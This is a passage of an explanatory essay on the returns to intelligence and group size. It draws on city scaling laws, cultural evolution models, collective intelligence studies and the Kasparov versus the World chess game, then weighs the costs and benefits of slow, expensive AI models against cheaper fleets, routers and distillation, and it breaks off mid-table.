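François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2026 that intelligence has a natural limit. He regards it as a conversion ratio, which measures how efficiently a system turns information into skill. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further improvements hardly matter once the ball is nearly round. Chollet accepts that the smartest people have not quite reached the limit. He also accepts that machines have greater speed and memory, but thinks people can get most of the same benefits from external tools.

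The remaining gain depends on how close people are to the limit. If they extract 80 percent of the useful information from their experience, a perfect learner could extract only 1.25 times as much. If they extract 1 percent, it could extract 100 times as much. Nobody knows the figure, and it probably varies by task. Computers showed that the best human chess players were far from the limit of chess. For elections and other political events, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people are already close to what anyone can predict.

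Some systems are hard to predict far ahead because small errors grow. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately makes the forecast useful for only two more days. A thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days. More intelligence may help a forecaster make better use of the measurements, but it cannot supply information that nobody has collected.

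Even where the bound holds, it limits efficiency but not total output. A perfectly efficient learner could still learn more from more data, work faster or run as multiple copies. External tools may also be a poor substitute for a larger memory. A notebook can store a thousand facts, but its owner still has to notice which two belong together. Critics of factored cognition raise this same difficulty.

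Small gains near a limit can also be valuable, as when accuracy per step approaches 100 percent. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* notes that a slight advantage can be worth far more than its size suggests in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything. These gains stop only where some error is unavoidable. If chance alone makes 1 percent of steps fail and nobody can correct the failures afterwards, even a perfect reasoner will complete a 69-step task only about half the time.

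## What human groups, cities and cultures show

Most experiments with teams of AI agents use fewer than ten members. Human groups range from three people in a laboratory to cities of millions, so they offer evidence about returns at much larger sizes.

### Cities

Cities are the best-known case of superlinear returns. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) fitted the power law from the first section to data from hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China, with population as the input. The exponents for wealth and innovation vary by measure, though 1.15 is often quoted for both. The table shows what some of these exponents imply for a city twice as large.

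| Quantity | Exponent | Total after doubling | Change per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs (US) | 1.34 | 2.53 times | +27% |
| New patents (US) | 1.27 | 2.41 times | +21% |
| Serious crimes (US) | 1.16 | 2.23 times | +12% |
| Total wages (US) | 1.12 | 2.17 times | +9% |
| Homes (US) | 1.00 | 2.00 times | 0% |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | 1.78 times | −11% |

At an exponent of 1.15, doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2.22, which is 11 percent more per person. *Universities Scale Like Cities* puts the gain at 15 percent, but a gain that large would require a city about 2.5 times as large.

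The usual explanation is that people in larger cities meet more people, specialise more and exchange more ideas. When a city's population doubles, the number of possible pairs of residents quadruples, but wages per person rise by only 9 percent. Housing costs also grow faster than population and absorb part of the gain.

The patent figures suggest another explanation, that larger cities produce more patents per resident almost entirely because a larger share of their residents are inventors. The number of inventors grows with city population with an exponent of 1.25, almost the same as the exponent for patents, so a city twice as large has only about 1 percent more patents per inventor.

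These exponents depend partly on where a city's boundary is drawn. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues, 2013) divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways, varying how densely populated a district had to be, and how many of its residents had to commute to the centre, for it to be included. Most measures, including total income, grew roughly in proportion to population wherever the boundaries were. Patents grew faster than population when the analysis included every town with more than 10,000 people, but the result was consistent with linear growth when the minimum was 50,000. The most inventive places for their size were university and business towns such as Cambridge, and some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years.

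American cities fit the original claim better. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) reports an exponent for US income of 1.08 with official boundaries and 1.04 with boundaries based on population density. Both are superlinear, but the gain in income per person from doubling a city's population falls from 5.7 to 2.8 percent. Most exponents are close to 1, and *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) warns that changing the definition of a city can turn superlinear growth into sublinear growth.

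The choice of statistical model can have the same effect. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) applied five models to 15 datasets. The models differ in how far they assume cities of the same size can stray from the trend, which affects how much the largest cities influence the result. For AIDS cases in Brazil, the exponent ranged from 0.61 to 1.13, so doubling a city's population could multiply its cases by 1.5 or by 2.2, depending on the model. Economic output in American cities was superlinear in all five models, with exponents between 1.11 and 1.14.

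Average wages can also rise with city size by chance alone, even when size has no effect on anyone's pay. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) simulates cities whose residents all draw their wages at random from the same skewed distribution. A few very high earners pull up the average in larger cities, while small cities often have none.

Able people also move to large cities. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) examined the wages of 1.29 million Swedish men, using population registers that included cognitive test scores. Total wages grew with population with an exponent of 1.082. Adjusting for education, experience, test scores and type of job left 34 percent of the excess over 1. A second estimate, based on men's wages before and after they moved to a larger area, put the share due to the area itself at 61 percent. The paper concludes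 that social interaction probably explains about half of the effect and the mix of residents explains the rest. If the same were true of American wages, the exponent of 1.12 would fall to 1.06, and doubling a city's population would make each resident about 4 percent more productive.

Comparing different cities also doesn't show what happens when one city grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (2026) follows American cities from 1969 to 2015. Comparing cities with each other gives a stable exponent of about 1.13 for wages, but following each city over time gives an average of 4 to 5. An exponent that high can come from national wage growth rather than from the city's own growth. If wages rise 5 percent a year for national reasons while a city's population grows 1 percent, the city's exponent is about 5. In *Scaling trajectories of cities* (2019), Keuschnigg found that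 superlinear growth over time in Sweden was highly robust only in the dominant cities.

### Population and technology

A larger population may also help a society keep difficult skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had much simpler tools than people on the mainland, and archaeological finds suggest that their ancestors had given up bone tools and fishing. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain these skills.

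In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few get lucky or find an improvement, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

b × (ln N + 0.58) − a

Here a is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and b measures how much learners differ. If a is eight times b, a population needs about 1,700 people to maintain its skill, so one of 1,000 loses skill in every generation and one of 10,000 gains it. For a harder skill, with a at ten times b, the population needs about 12,000 people.

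Returns to population in this model are strongly sublinear, because each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount to the rate of progress. But gains and losses accumulate over generations, so two populations on either side of the dividing line can end up with very different technology, even if they started with the same abilities.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the idea in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. This implies an exponent of about 0.3. The relationship was loose. Tikopia, with 1,500 people, had 22 kinds of tools, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19.

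Other researchers found no such effect. Collard, Kemery and Banks (2005) compared 20 hunter-gatherer populations and found that the risk of running out of food explained their toolkits better than population size did. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that Henrich's model works only under implausible conditions and conflicts with much of the archaeological evidence. Causation could also run the other way in the Pacific, because better fishing tools can feed more people.

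Experiments avoid that last problem by assigning people to groups of different sizes. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2 to 16 players learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. This supports the mechanism, but a short computer game can't show how much population mattered in Tasmania. The evidence against the theory comes mainly from hunter-gatherers, who may learn from neighbouring groups that a population count leaves out.

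### One champion against 50,000 voters

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Computer analysis later showed that the team could still have forced a draw after move 50.

Voting alone doesn't explain why the team did so well. Three years earlier, another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a team that chose its moves by public vote. For Kasparov's game, the organisers set up a discussion forum and appointed four young players to recommend moves. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered suggestions from the forum, strong players and chess programs into a growing tree of moves and replies. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the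 10th to the 50th. On move 18, the other three advisers all preferred a different move, but hers, which the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had found, won by 43 to 35 percent.

A few strong players therefore did much of the searching, and the tree let others check their ideas and avoid repeating work. Most of the 50,000 only had to recognise a good argument. But the team's dependence on Krush hurt it when her advice was wrong or late. On move 54, it chose her suggestion over another adviser's move that would have held the draw. On move 58, an email problem delayed her advice, and a weaker move won the vote.

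The game shows that a well-organised group can come close to the best individual in the world on a problem with long chains of dependent moves, if someone keeps the whole analysis in one place. But one game cannot measure how performance changes with group size, and the two sides had very unequal resources. The team had far more labour and 30 hours to analyse and vote on each move. Kasparov had only 12 hours, but he could read the team's public discussion.

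### Group intelligence and diversity

Some people do better than others across many kinds of tests, and psychologists have asked whether the same is true of groups. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In their first study, one general factor explained 43 percent of the variation between groups. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better when members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking more equally.

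Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Bates and Gupta (2017) studied 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that groups did no better when members took equal turns. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, combined data from 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way group members worked together predicted performance better than their individual skills did.

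The studies may disagree partly because of who took part. If everyone in a study has similar ability, individual ability cannot explain much of the difference between groups. Even the favourable results rank small groups against each other, so they don't show whether ten people are more intelligent than five, or by how much.

Lu Hong and Scott Page proved a theorem in 2004 that seems to favour varied groups over talented ones. In their model, group members take turns improving a proposed solution until nobody can improve it further. The model has a limited number of types of problem solver, one of which is best on average. No type always reaches the best solution alone, but at least one type can improve any inferior solution. Under these conditions, if the pool of candidates is large enough, there is some group size at which a randomly chosen group beats an equally large group of the best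 individuals.

The proof depends on the best solvers in a very large pool all being the same type, so they all get stuck in the same places. A large random group contains every type, so someone can always make progress. Suppose the best type solves 80 percent of problems. A hundred solvers of that type still solve 80 percent, while a group with every type solves them all, even if most members are weak.

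In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified a gap in the proof of this result. The proof needs a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value. She also argued that the corrected theorem follows almost trivially from its assumptions and provides no evidence about diversity among people. Real experts differ from one another, so the members of a team of the ten best engineers do not all think alike.

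Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which the solvers differed more realistically. Random groups of ten averaged 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for groups of the ten best, a much smaller advantage than the theorem might suggest. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that groups of the best performers can do better when good solutions lie close to other good solutions, because expertise then carries over between problems. Diversity helps when it supplies a missing method, which the theorem assumes a random group will have.

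### Small and large teams in science

Large teams also seem to do different work from small ones. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each work replaced the sources it built on:

disruption = (x − y) / (x + y + z)

Here x is the number of later works that cite only the new paper, y the number that cite both it and its sources, and z the number that cite only the sources. A paper with x = 60, y = 20 and z = 20 scores 0.4. The score is high when most later works cite the new paper without its sources, and negative when more of them cite both than cite the new paper alone.

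As teams grew from one member to 50, the average disruption of their papers fell by about 70 percentile points. The pattern remained when the researchers compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes. Larger teams more often developed recent, popular ideas, while smaller ones drew on older and less popular work.

The finding suggests that the number of papers is a poor measure of returns to team size, because a large team and a small one may not be producing the same thing. It doesn't prove that adding people makes a team less original. Scientists may form large teams for projects whose goal is already clear, such as building a detector, and work alone on stranger questions. A longer reference list also gives later authors more sources to cite, which can lower a paper's score.

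### Firms and exceptional thinkers

Companies and research organisations are the closest existing equivalent of a large group of cooperating AI agents. Genewein and colleagues use such groups to set their standard for superintelligence: a system should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

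Ten thousand people working for ten years do as much work as 2,500 people in 40-year careers. Yet nobody would count on 10,000 ordinary physicists to match Einstein's theory of general relativity. One reason is that the group may include no one with the necessary ability. If one person in a million has it, a random group of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person.

The company may have all the necessary knowledge, but it is spread across thousands of people's memories. Suppose each of 10,000 employees writes 500 words a week about what they have learned. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 333 hours to read one week's notes. Managers therefore work from summaries, which may leave out the detail that matters. Someone with an unusual idea also has to convince people who may not understand it or may prefer a safer project.

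The comparison is somewhat unfair to firms, because few of them try to produce fundamental theories and those that do can hire exceptional people. Claude Shannon worked at Bell Labs when he published his theory of information as sole author in 1948. The company gave him time and colleagues, but it could not have replaced him with a committee of average engineers.

Firms can do far more than any individual when a job needs more work or knowledge than fits into one life. An airliner has millions of parts, and a designer who spent one hour on each of three million would need about 1,500 working years. In 2015, two groups of physicists published a paper with more than 5,000 authors, giving their joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. They had to build and run enormous detectors as well as interpret the results. Organisations can also continue a project after everyone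 who started it has retired.

### What carries over to copies of one AI

Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to people working in parallel and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of an AI can easily work in parallel too. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much otherwise identical language models can gain from working together, even if each starts with different instructions.

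People specialise partly because learning a profession takes years. A model that already knows both chemistry and law gains less from dividing those subjects among its copies, though the copies can still read different documents or run different experiments. The copies also share many of their errors, as the voting experiments showed, and in Hong and Page's theorem a group of identical solvers does no better than one solver. About half of the Swedish wage effect seems to come from larger groups attracting more talented members, which a larger group of copies would not do.

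Developers could create diversity by training some copies for particular jobs. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI could become a specialist by replaying many lifetimes of experience, then run as many copies of itself as the work requires. A human organisation has to train or hire each specialist separately. But specialising an AI requires extra training, and specialists derived from the same model may keep many of its blind spots.

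Communication is a clearer advantage. Genewein and colleagues argue that human organisations need many layers of management partly because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI director might communicate with every worker. Copies of a model can also share what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters. Reading is still limited, since 1,000-token reports from 10,000 copies add up to ten million tokens, a hundred times the reading limit in the earlier example. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence sees a possible benefit in slow communication, because it forces people to form compact ideas of the world and of each other. Systems that can exchange everything may need to do this less.

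Copied memory would remove the difficulty that Henrich's model describes. If a copy loses nothing, a is zero, so even a tiny population keeps every skill. But b, which measures how much learners differ, may also be close to zero if the copies all learn the same things. A larger population then adds almost nothing, because its best member is no better than the rest. To keep improving, the copies would need to try different things and reliably tell which attempt worked best.

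## When a slow superhuman system is worth its price

A slow system has to earn back both its price and the time it takes. Suppose it solves a problem with probability p, the solution would be worth V today, the wait is t and the cost is C. Its expected value is

p × V × 0.5^(t / h) − C

where h is the time in which the solution loses half its value. A solution can lose value because a competitor finds it first, or because the decision that depends on it cannot wait.

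Suppose the solution to a problem is worth $1 million today. A slow superhuman system needs two months, succeeds 80 percent of the time and costs $200,000. A fleet of weaker systems needs a week, succeeds 10 percent of the time and costs $20,000. In the table, a week is a quarter of a month.

| Time for the value to halve | Slow system | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | −$150,000 | $51,000 |
| One month | $0 | $64,000 |
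| Two months | $200,000 | $72,000 |
| One year | $513,000 | $79,000 |
| Never | $600,000 | $80,000 |

The two options are equally good when the solution's value halves about every 38 days. That figure depends on how much the solution is worth, because delay removes a share of the value while the cost stays fixed. If the value halves monthly, the slow system is the better choice when the solution is worth more than about $1.55 million. If the value halves in less than about 18 days, the slow system is the worse choice however much the solution is worth, because the delay more than cancels its higher chance of success.

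The formula also leaves out any cost of failure beyond the price. If the buyer can't recognise a wrong answer, and acting on one costs $100,000, the expected loss is $90,000 with the fleet and $20,000 with the slow system. At a one-year half-life, the fleet is then worth about −$11,000 and the slow system $493,000.

### Running the fleet again

This comparison gives the slow system ten times the fleet's budget, so the buyer could run ten fleets at once for the same $200,000. If their attempts are independent and the buyer can check the answers, at least one fleet succeeds 65 percent of the time. With a one-year half-life, the ten fleets are worth about $442,000, somewhat less than the slow system. With a one-month half-life, they are worth about $348,000, while the slow system is worth nothing.

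When the value lasts, running one fleet a week until one succeeds is better still. For this situation, METR describes a measure that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. It comes to $200,000 per solution for the fleet and $250,000 for the slow system. If the value halves every year, a buyer can expect about $673,000 from rerunning the fleet until it succeeds and $617,000 from doing the same with the slow system. With these numbers, the slow system is never the better choice if attempts are independent.

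The result reverses if the fleet keeps failing on the same problems. Suppose it solves the same one problem in ten every time and can never solve the other nine. Ten fleets then have the same 10 percent chance as one, and at a one-year half-life the buyer loses about $101,000 on average. The case for the slow system therefore depends on problems that the fleet can't solve however often it tries.

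### Which tasks can wait

Open mathematical problems lose value slowly. Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of them, came up with one of his best known in 1931, so waiting two more months for a solution would hardly have mattered. A proof is also easy to check once someone has written it in a formal language.

Choosing a drug target, the molecule in the body that a drug should act on, can usually wait too. If a two-month delay shortens a ten-year sales period by two months, the company loses less than 2 percent of its sales. Checking a target is slow and expensive, which makes a fleet's many guesses less useful. Suppose each test costs $50 million. If 5 percent of a system's suggestions are right, the company spends $1 billion on tests per success. Doubling that rate to 10 percent would save $500 million per success, so a system that did this could be worth buying even if it cost far more than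 $200,000.

Long-range plans, such as where a city should get its water in 50 years, also leave time for slow thinking. But unlike a mathematical result, such a plan can't be checked for decades, so the buyer doesn't know whether the slow system's chance of success is 80 percent or 20 percent.

In trading, an opportunity may disappear as soon as another trader notices it. In conversation, a reply may lose half its value in seconds, but a very capable system still gains little from its speed, because the other person sets the pace. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the example of a customer support agent, who can go only as fast as the customer. According to the essay, intelligence should matter most in complex and novel projects, where good choices compound. If a plan has twice as many steps as necessary and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes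 four times as long.

Many urgent tasks include work that can be done in advance, and a slow system may be worth its price for that work. Defenders need an answer during a cyberattack before the intruder has copied the data, but they may have months to prepare. In July 2026, Anthropic described using its Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Willison (2026) puts the cost at $100,000 in tokens. A trading firm can likewise let a slow system design a strategy and a fast one carry it out.

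### Answers that people can use again

A slow answer that costs $200,000 is expensive for one use, but only 20 cents per use if people use it a million times. Proofs, computer programs and chemical recipes can be reused this way because they are easy to store and copy, and their methods may also help with other problems. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial intelligence* reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days of one AI result in mathematics in 2026.

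A slow system can also train a faster one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. A search then used these estimates to explore about 800 continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, DeepMind's training process adjusted the network so that its first choice came closer to the search's choice, and its prediction closer to the actual result. Searches using the improved network found still better moves, and the cycle repeated.

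Each round of slow search therefore made later play stronger without making it slower. Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex systems trained this way. Even after training, the network plays better with search than without it.

Language model developers do something similar through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Epoch AI describes distillation as one reason the cost of a given ability falls. Suppose a large model answers a type of question for $2 and a distilled one for 2 cents. If distillation requires 100,000 of the large model's answers and $50,000 of training, it costs $250,000 and pays for itself after about 126,000 questions. At a million questions, the total is $270,000 instead of $2 million. A developer may therefore gain from a slow model even if few customers buy it.

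AlphaZero had two advantages that most slow systems lack. The rules of the game decided who won, so training corrected the search's mistakes, and the system could play as many games as it needed. A model that learns from unchecked business plans will also learn their errors. The solution to a problem that comes up only once, such as one company's legal dispute, may have no later use.

Some abilities may also be hard to distill into a small model. A small model that answers in one quick pass can't do much serial work, however good its teacher model is. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities as agents.

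Finally, the owner of a slow system doesn't get all of the benefit. A published proof also helps people who paid nothing for it. Competitors may benefit too by distilling the model, which developers try to prevent. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Codersera's online guide to Anthropic's most expensive line of models, requests that look like distillation go to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead.

### What customers have paid for

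GPT-4.5 is an early example of a large model that cost too much for most of its users. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) compared these prices with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and $15 and $60 for o1, which reasoned before it answered.

In April, OpenAI told developers that they would lose API access to GPT-4.5 on July 14, less than five months after its launch. Individual ChatGPT users could still choose the model at that point, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most uses, which both cost $2 per million input tokens.

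Glenn Lockwood, who helped Microsoft train a very large model, thinks the industry learned that such models were not worth the trouble. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) estimates from prices that one copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips, compared with eight for GPT-4o. This is a guess that assumes OpenAI earned the same margin on both. Some developers did notice a difference in quality. One wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025) that GPT-4.1 was good enough for most applications but far below GPT-4.5 on his own tests.

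GPT-4.5's short time on the market is weak evidence about slow superhuman systems. The model was neither superhuman nor especially slow, and it competed with reasoning models that were often better at hard problems and cost less per token. Its short run does suggest that customers won't pay 15 times as much for a modest improvement on work that a cheaper model already does well.

In 2026, the price difference between the top two tiers was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, the next model down. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 scored 5.7 percent higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which performs close to Fable 5 at half the token price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims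 its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*.

In the autumn, OpenAI customers who could wait eleven weeks also got nearly the same result for much less money. OpenAI's figures put the new GPT-6.2 Sol only half a point behind September's GPT-6 Astra on a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol.

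A higher price can be worth paying when failures are expensive. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own results on a software benchmark, where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 62.3 percent. If those were the success rates on a company's own jobs, and each failure cost $50 of a programmer's time, Fable 5.2 would save $3.80 per job on average, so it would be worth choosing whenever its extra cost per job was lower than that.

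The more expensive model isn't always slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations of computer use in which Astra succeeded on 72.6 percent of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tokens cost about half as much, succeeded on 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

We can learn little from prices for ordinary work about problems that nobody has solved. For these, the best evidence comes from a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each attempt was limited to $300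 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, for $218 and $247, and each took about 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. At $300 per attempt, each solution cost about $10,000, counting the failures.

Astra's budget was larger than this because the test initially priced its tokens at Sol's lower rates. Its failed attempts stopped only after using about $550. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score and removed a third solution that had cost $405.

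They also ran further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all the runs, it resolved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

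Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five. On 56 others, it failed all 172 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its average chance on those 56 was probably below 2 percent. It seems much more likely that Astra keeps failing on the same problems than that it has an equal chance on all of them. Still, conjectures 548 and 571 would have looked impossible after two failures, so Astra might have solved a few of the 56 with more attempts.

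All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about 11 times the benchmark's nominal $20,000, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Solutions therefore grew roughly as spending to the power of 0.4. The exponent is rough because the researchers spent part of the money solving the same conjectures again and changed how the agent worked.

The results also show that a general score can reveal little about the hardest tasks. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Only Astra resolved any of the conjectures, but the other models had only one attempt at each. If Sol had a 50 percent chance of resolving each of the two conjectures that Astra resolved in the benchmark run, it would still have missed both a quarter of the time.

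By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Better models, larger budgets or both could explain the difference.

Counting only the cost of successful runs can make research look very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten open problems in August, and said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. That is about $200 per problem, close to what Astra's two benchmark successes cost, but those two successes took 68 attempts. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, makes the same point about OpenAI's figure, and adds that it leaves out the cost of developing Astra.

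In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of up to 12 pages. Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times and checks the results, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on Kimi K3, a less capable model from Moonshot, solved none at a similar cost of about $2,000.

The first seven solutions cost about $5 each with Astra. ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost over $900 each, which is worth paying for a valuable theorem but not for homework. The Kimi system had a slightly larger budget than ProofCouncil, but all its submissions contained major errors. Ten problems are a small sample, and the systems around the two models also differed, but the gap in results is too large to attribute to price.

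### Sending only hard questions to the expensive model

Most users have both easy and hard questions, so they don't need to use one model for everything. A router is a program that guesses how hard each question is and sends it to a suitable model. OpenAI's three tiers suggest such a division. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as suited to routine extraction and summaries, Sol to regular coding and agent work, and Astra to the hardest jobs. In September, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from Luna, $10 from Sol and $50 from Astra.

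Suppose a company has 1,000 questions that need 1,000 output tokens each. Astra would answer them all for $50. If a router sends 900 to Luna, 90 to Sol and the ten hardest to Astra, the cost falls to $1.85. But hard questions often need much longer answers. If each of the ten needs 100,000 tokens, the total is about $51 with the router and $100 without it. The router then saves only about half, because nearly all of the $51 goes to questions that need Astra.

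A router can also be wrong. If each of the ten hard questions is worth $100 and the router sends two of them to a model that fails, the company loses $200, which is more than the $48 it saved by routing in the first example. Routing therefore works best when mistakes cost little or are easy to notice.

In principle, one could use Erol and colleagues' measure to find the cheapest option for each problem, with a human expert as one of the options. This gives a useful lower limit on cost, but a real router doesn't know each option's chance of success in advance.

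A buyer who can check answers can instead try the cheap system first. The fleet in the opening example costs a tenth as much as the slow system and succeeds a tenth of the time. Trying it first costs $20,000 and saves $20,000 on average, so the buyer breaks even if the slow system can solve everything the fleet can. The extra week makes little difference at a one-year half-life. Trying the fleet first is clearly better if it solves some problems that the slow system would miss.

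Two models can also split a single task. In November, Meta released Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes it as doing repetitive work while a larger model plans. This helps if the plan needs most of the intelligence and the remaining steps need most of the tokens. When a step is harder than expected, the cheap model has to detect this and call the larger one.

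### Whether high costs last

A system that is too expensive today may be affordable later, which affects what to buy and when. Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much prices will fall.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ord thinks it has improved recent models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer. He also thinks it takes a lot of reinforcement learning to produce a small improvement. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning.

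In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord adds that longer reasoning will be limited by how much of it developers can provide and how much customers can pay. He expects developers to return partly to ordinary training on large amounts of text, and eventually to combine all three ways of using more computing power.

Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve, and that hard tasks may need many steps. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods could also change the slope. In one smaller study, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one as training increased.

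Epoch AI's main objection is that costs fall rapidly, as described earlier. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs overall fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 next year and $500 the year after.

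The falling price of older abilities helps only customers who don't need the newest system. Ord's data on agent costs covered only models that were among the best when released, so they could not show this fall in price.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes between a model that uses more tokens because it is doing a larger task and one that uses more because it is thinking harder about a task of the same size. Suppose an AI spends $5 on a job that would take a person an hour and cost $100. If the next model spends $50 on a ten-hour job, which would cost $1,000 for a person to do, the AI still costs 5 percent as much as the person. Developers can keep moving to larger tasks this way without making AI less competitive. If the next model instead spends $50 on the same one-hour job, it costs half as much as a person, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive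 as the person.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from AI completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what a person would cost, but he illustrated the idea with invented data. He also expects returns to diminish near the limit of what a model can do. In some areas where answers are easy to check, each doubling of task length might take eight times the computing, which would make the AI four times as expensive relative to a person. For long tasks, this would support Ord's concern.

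When no human can do the work, a customer can't judge the system's price by what a human would charge. A customer who wants a proof that mathematicians have failed to find has to compare the price with the value of the proof and with what they would lose by waiting. If the price of the slow system in the opening example fell from $200,000 to $20,000 in a year and nothing else changed, waiting that year would save $180,000.

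| Time for the value to halve | Buy now | Wait a year, then buy |
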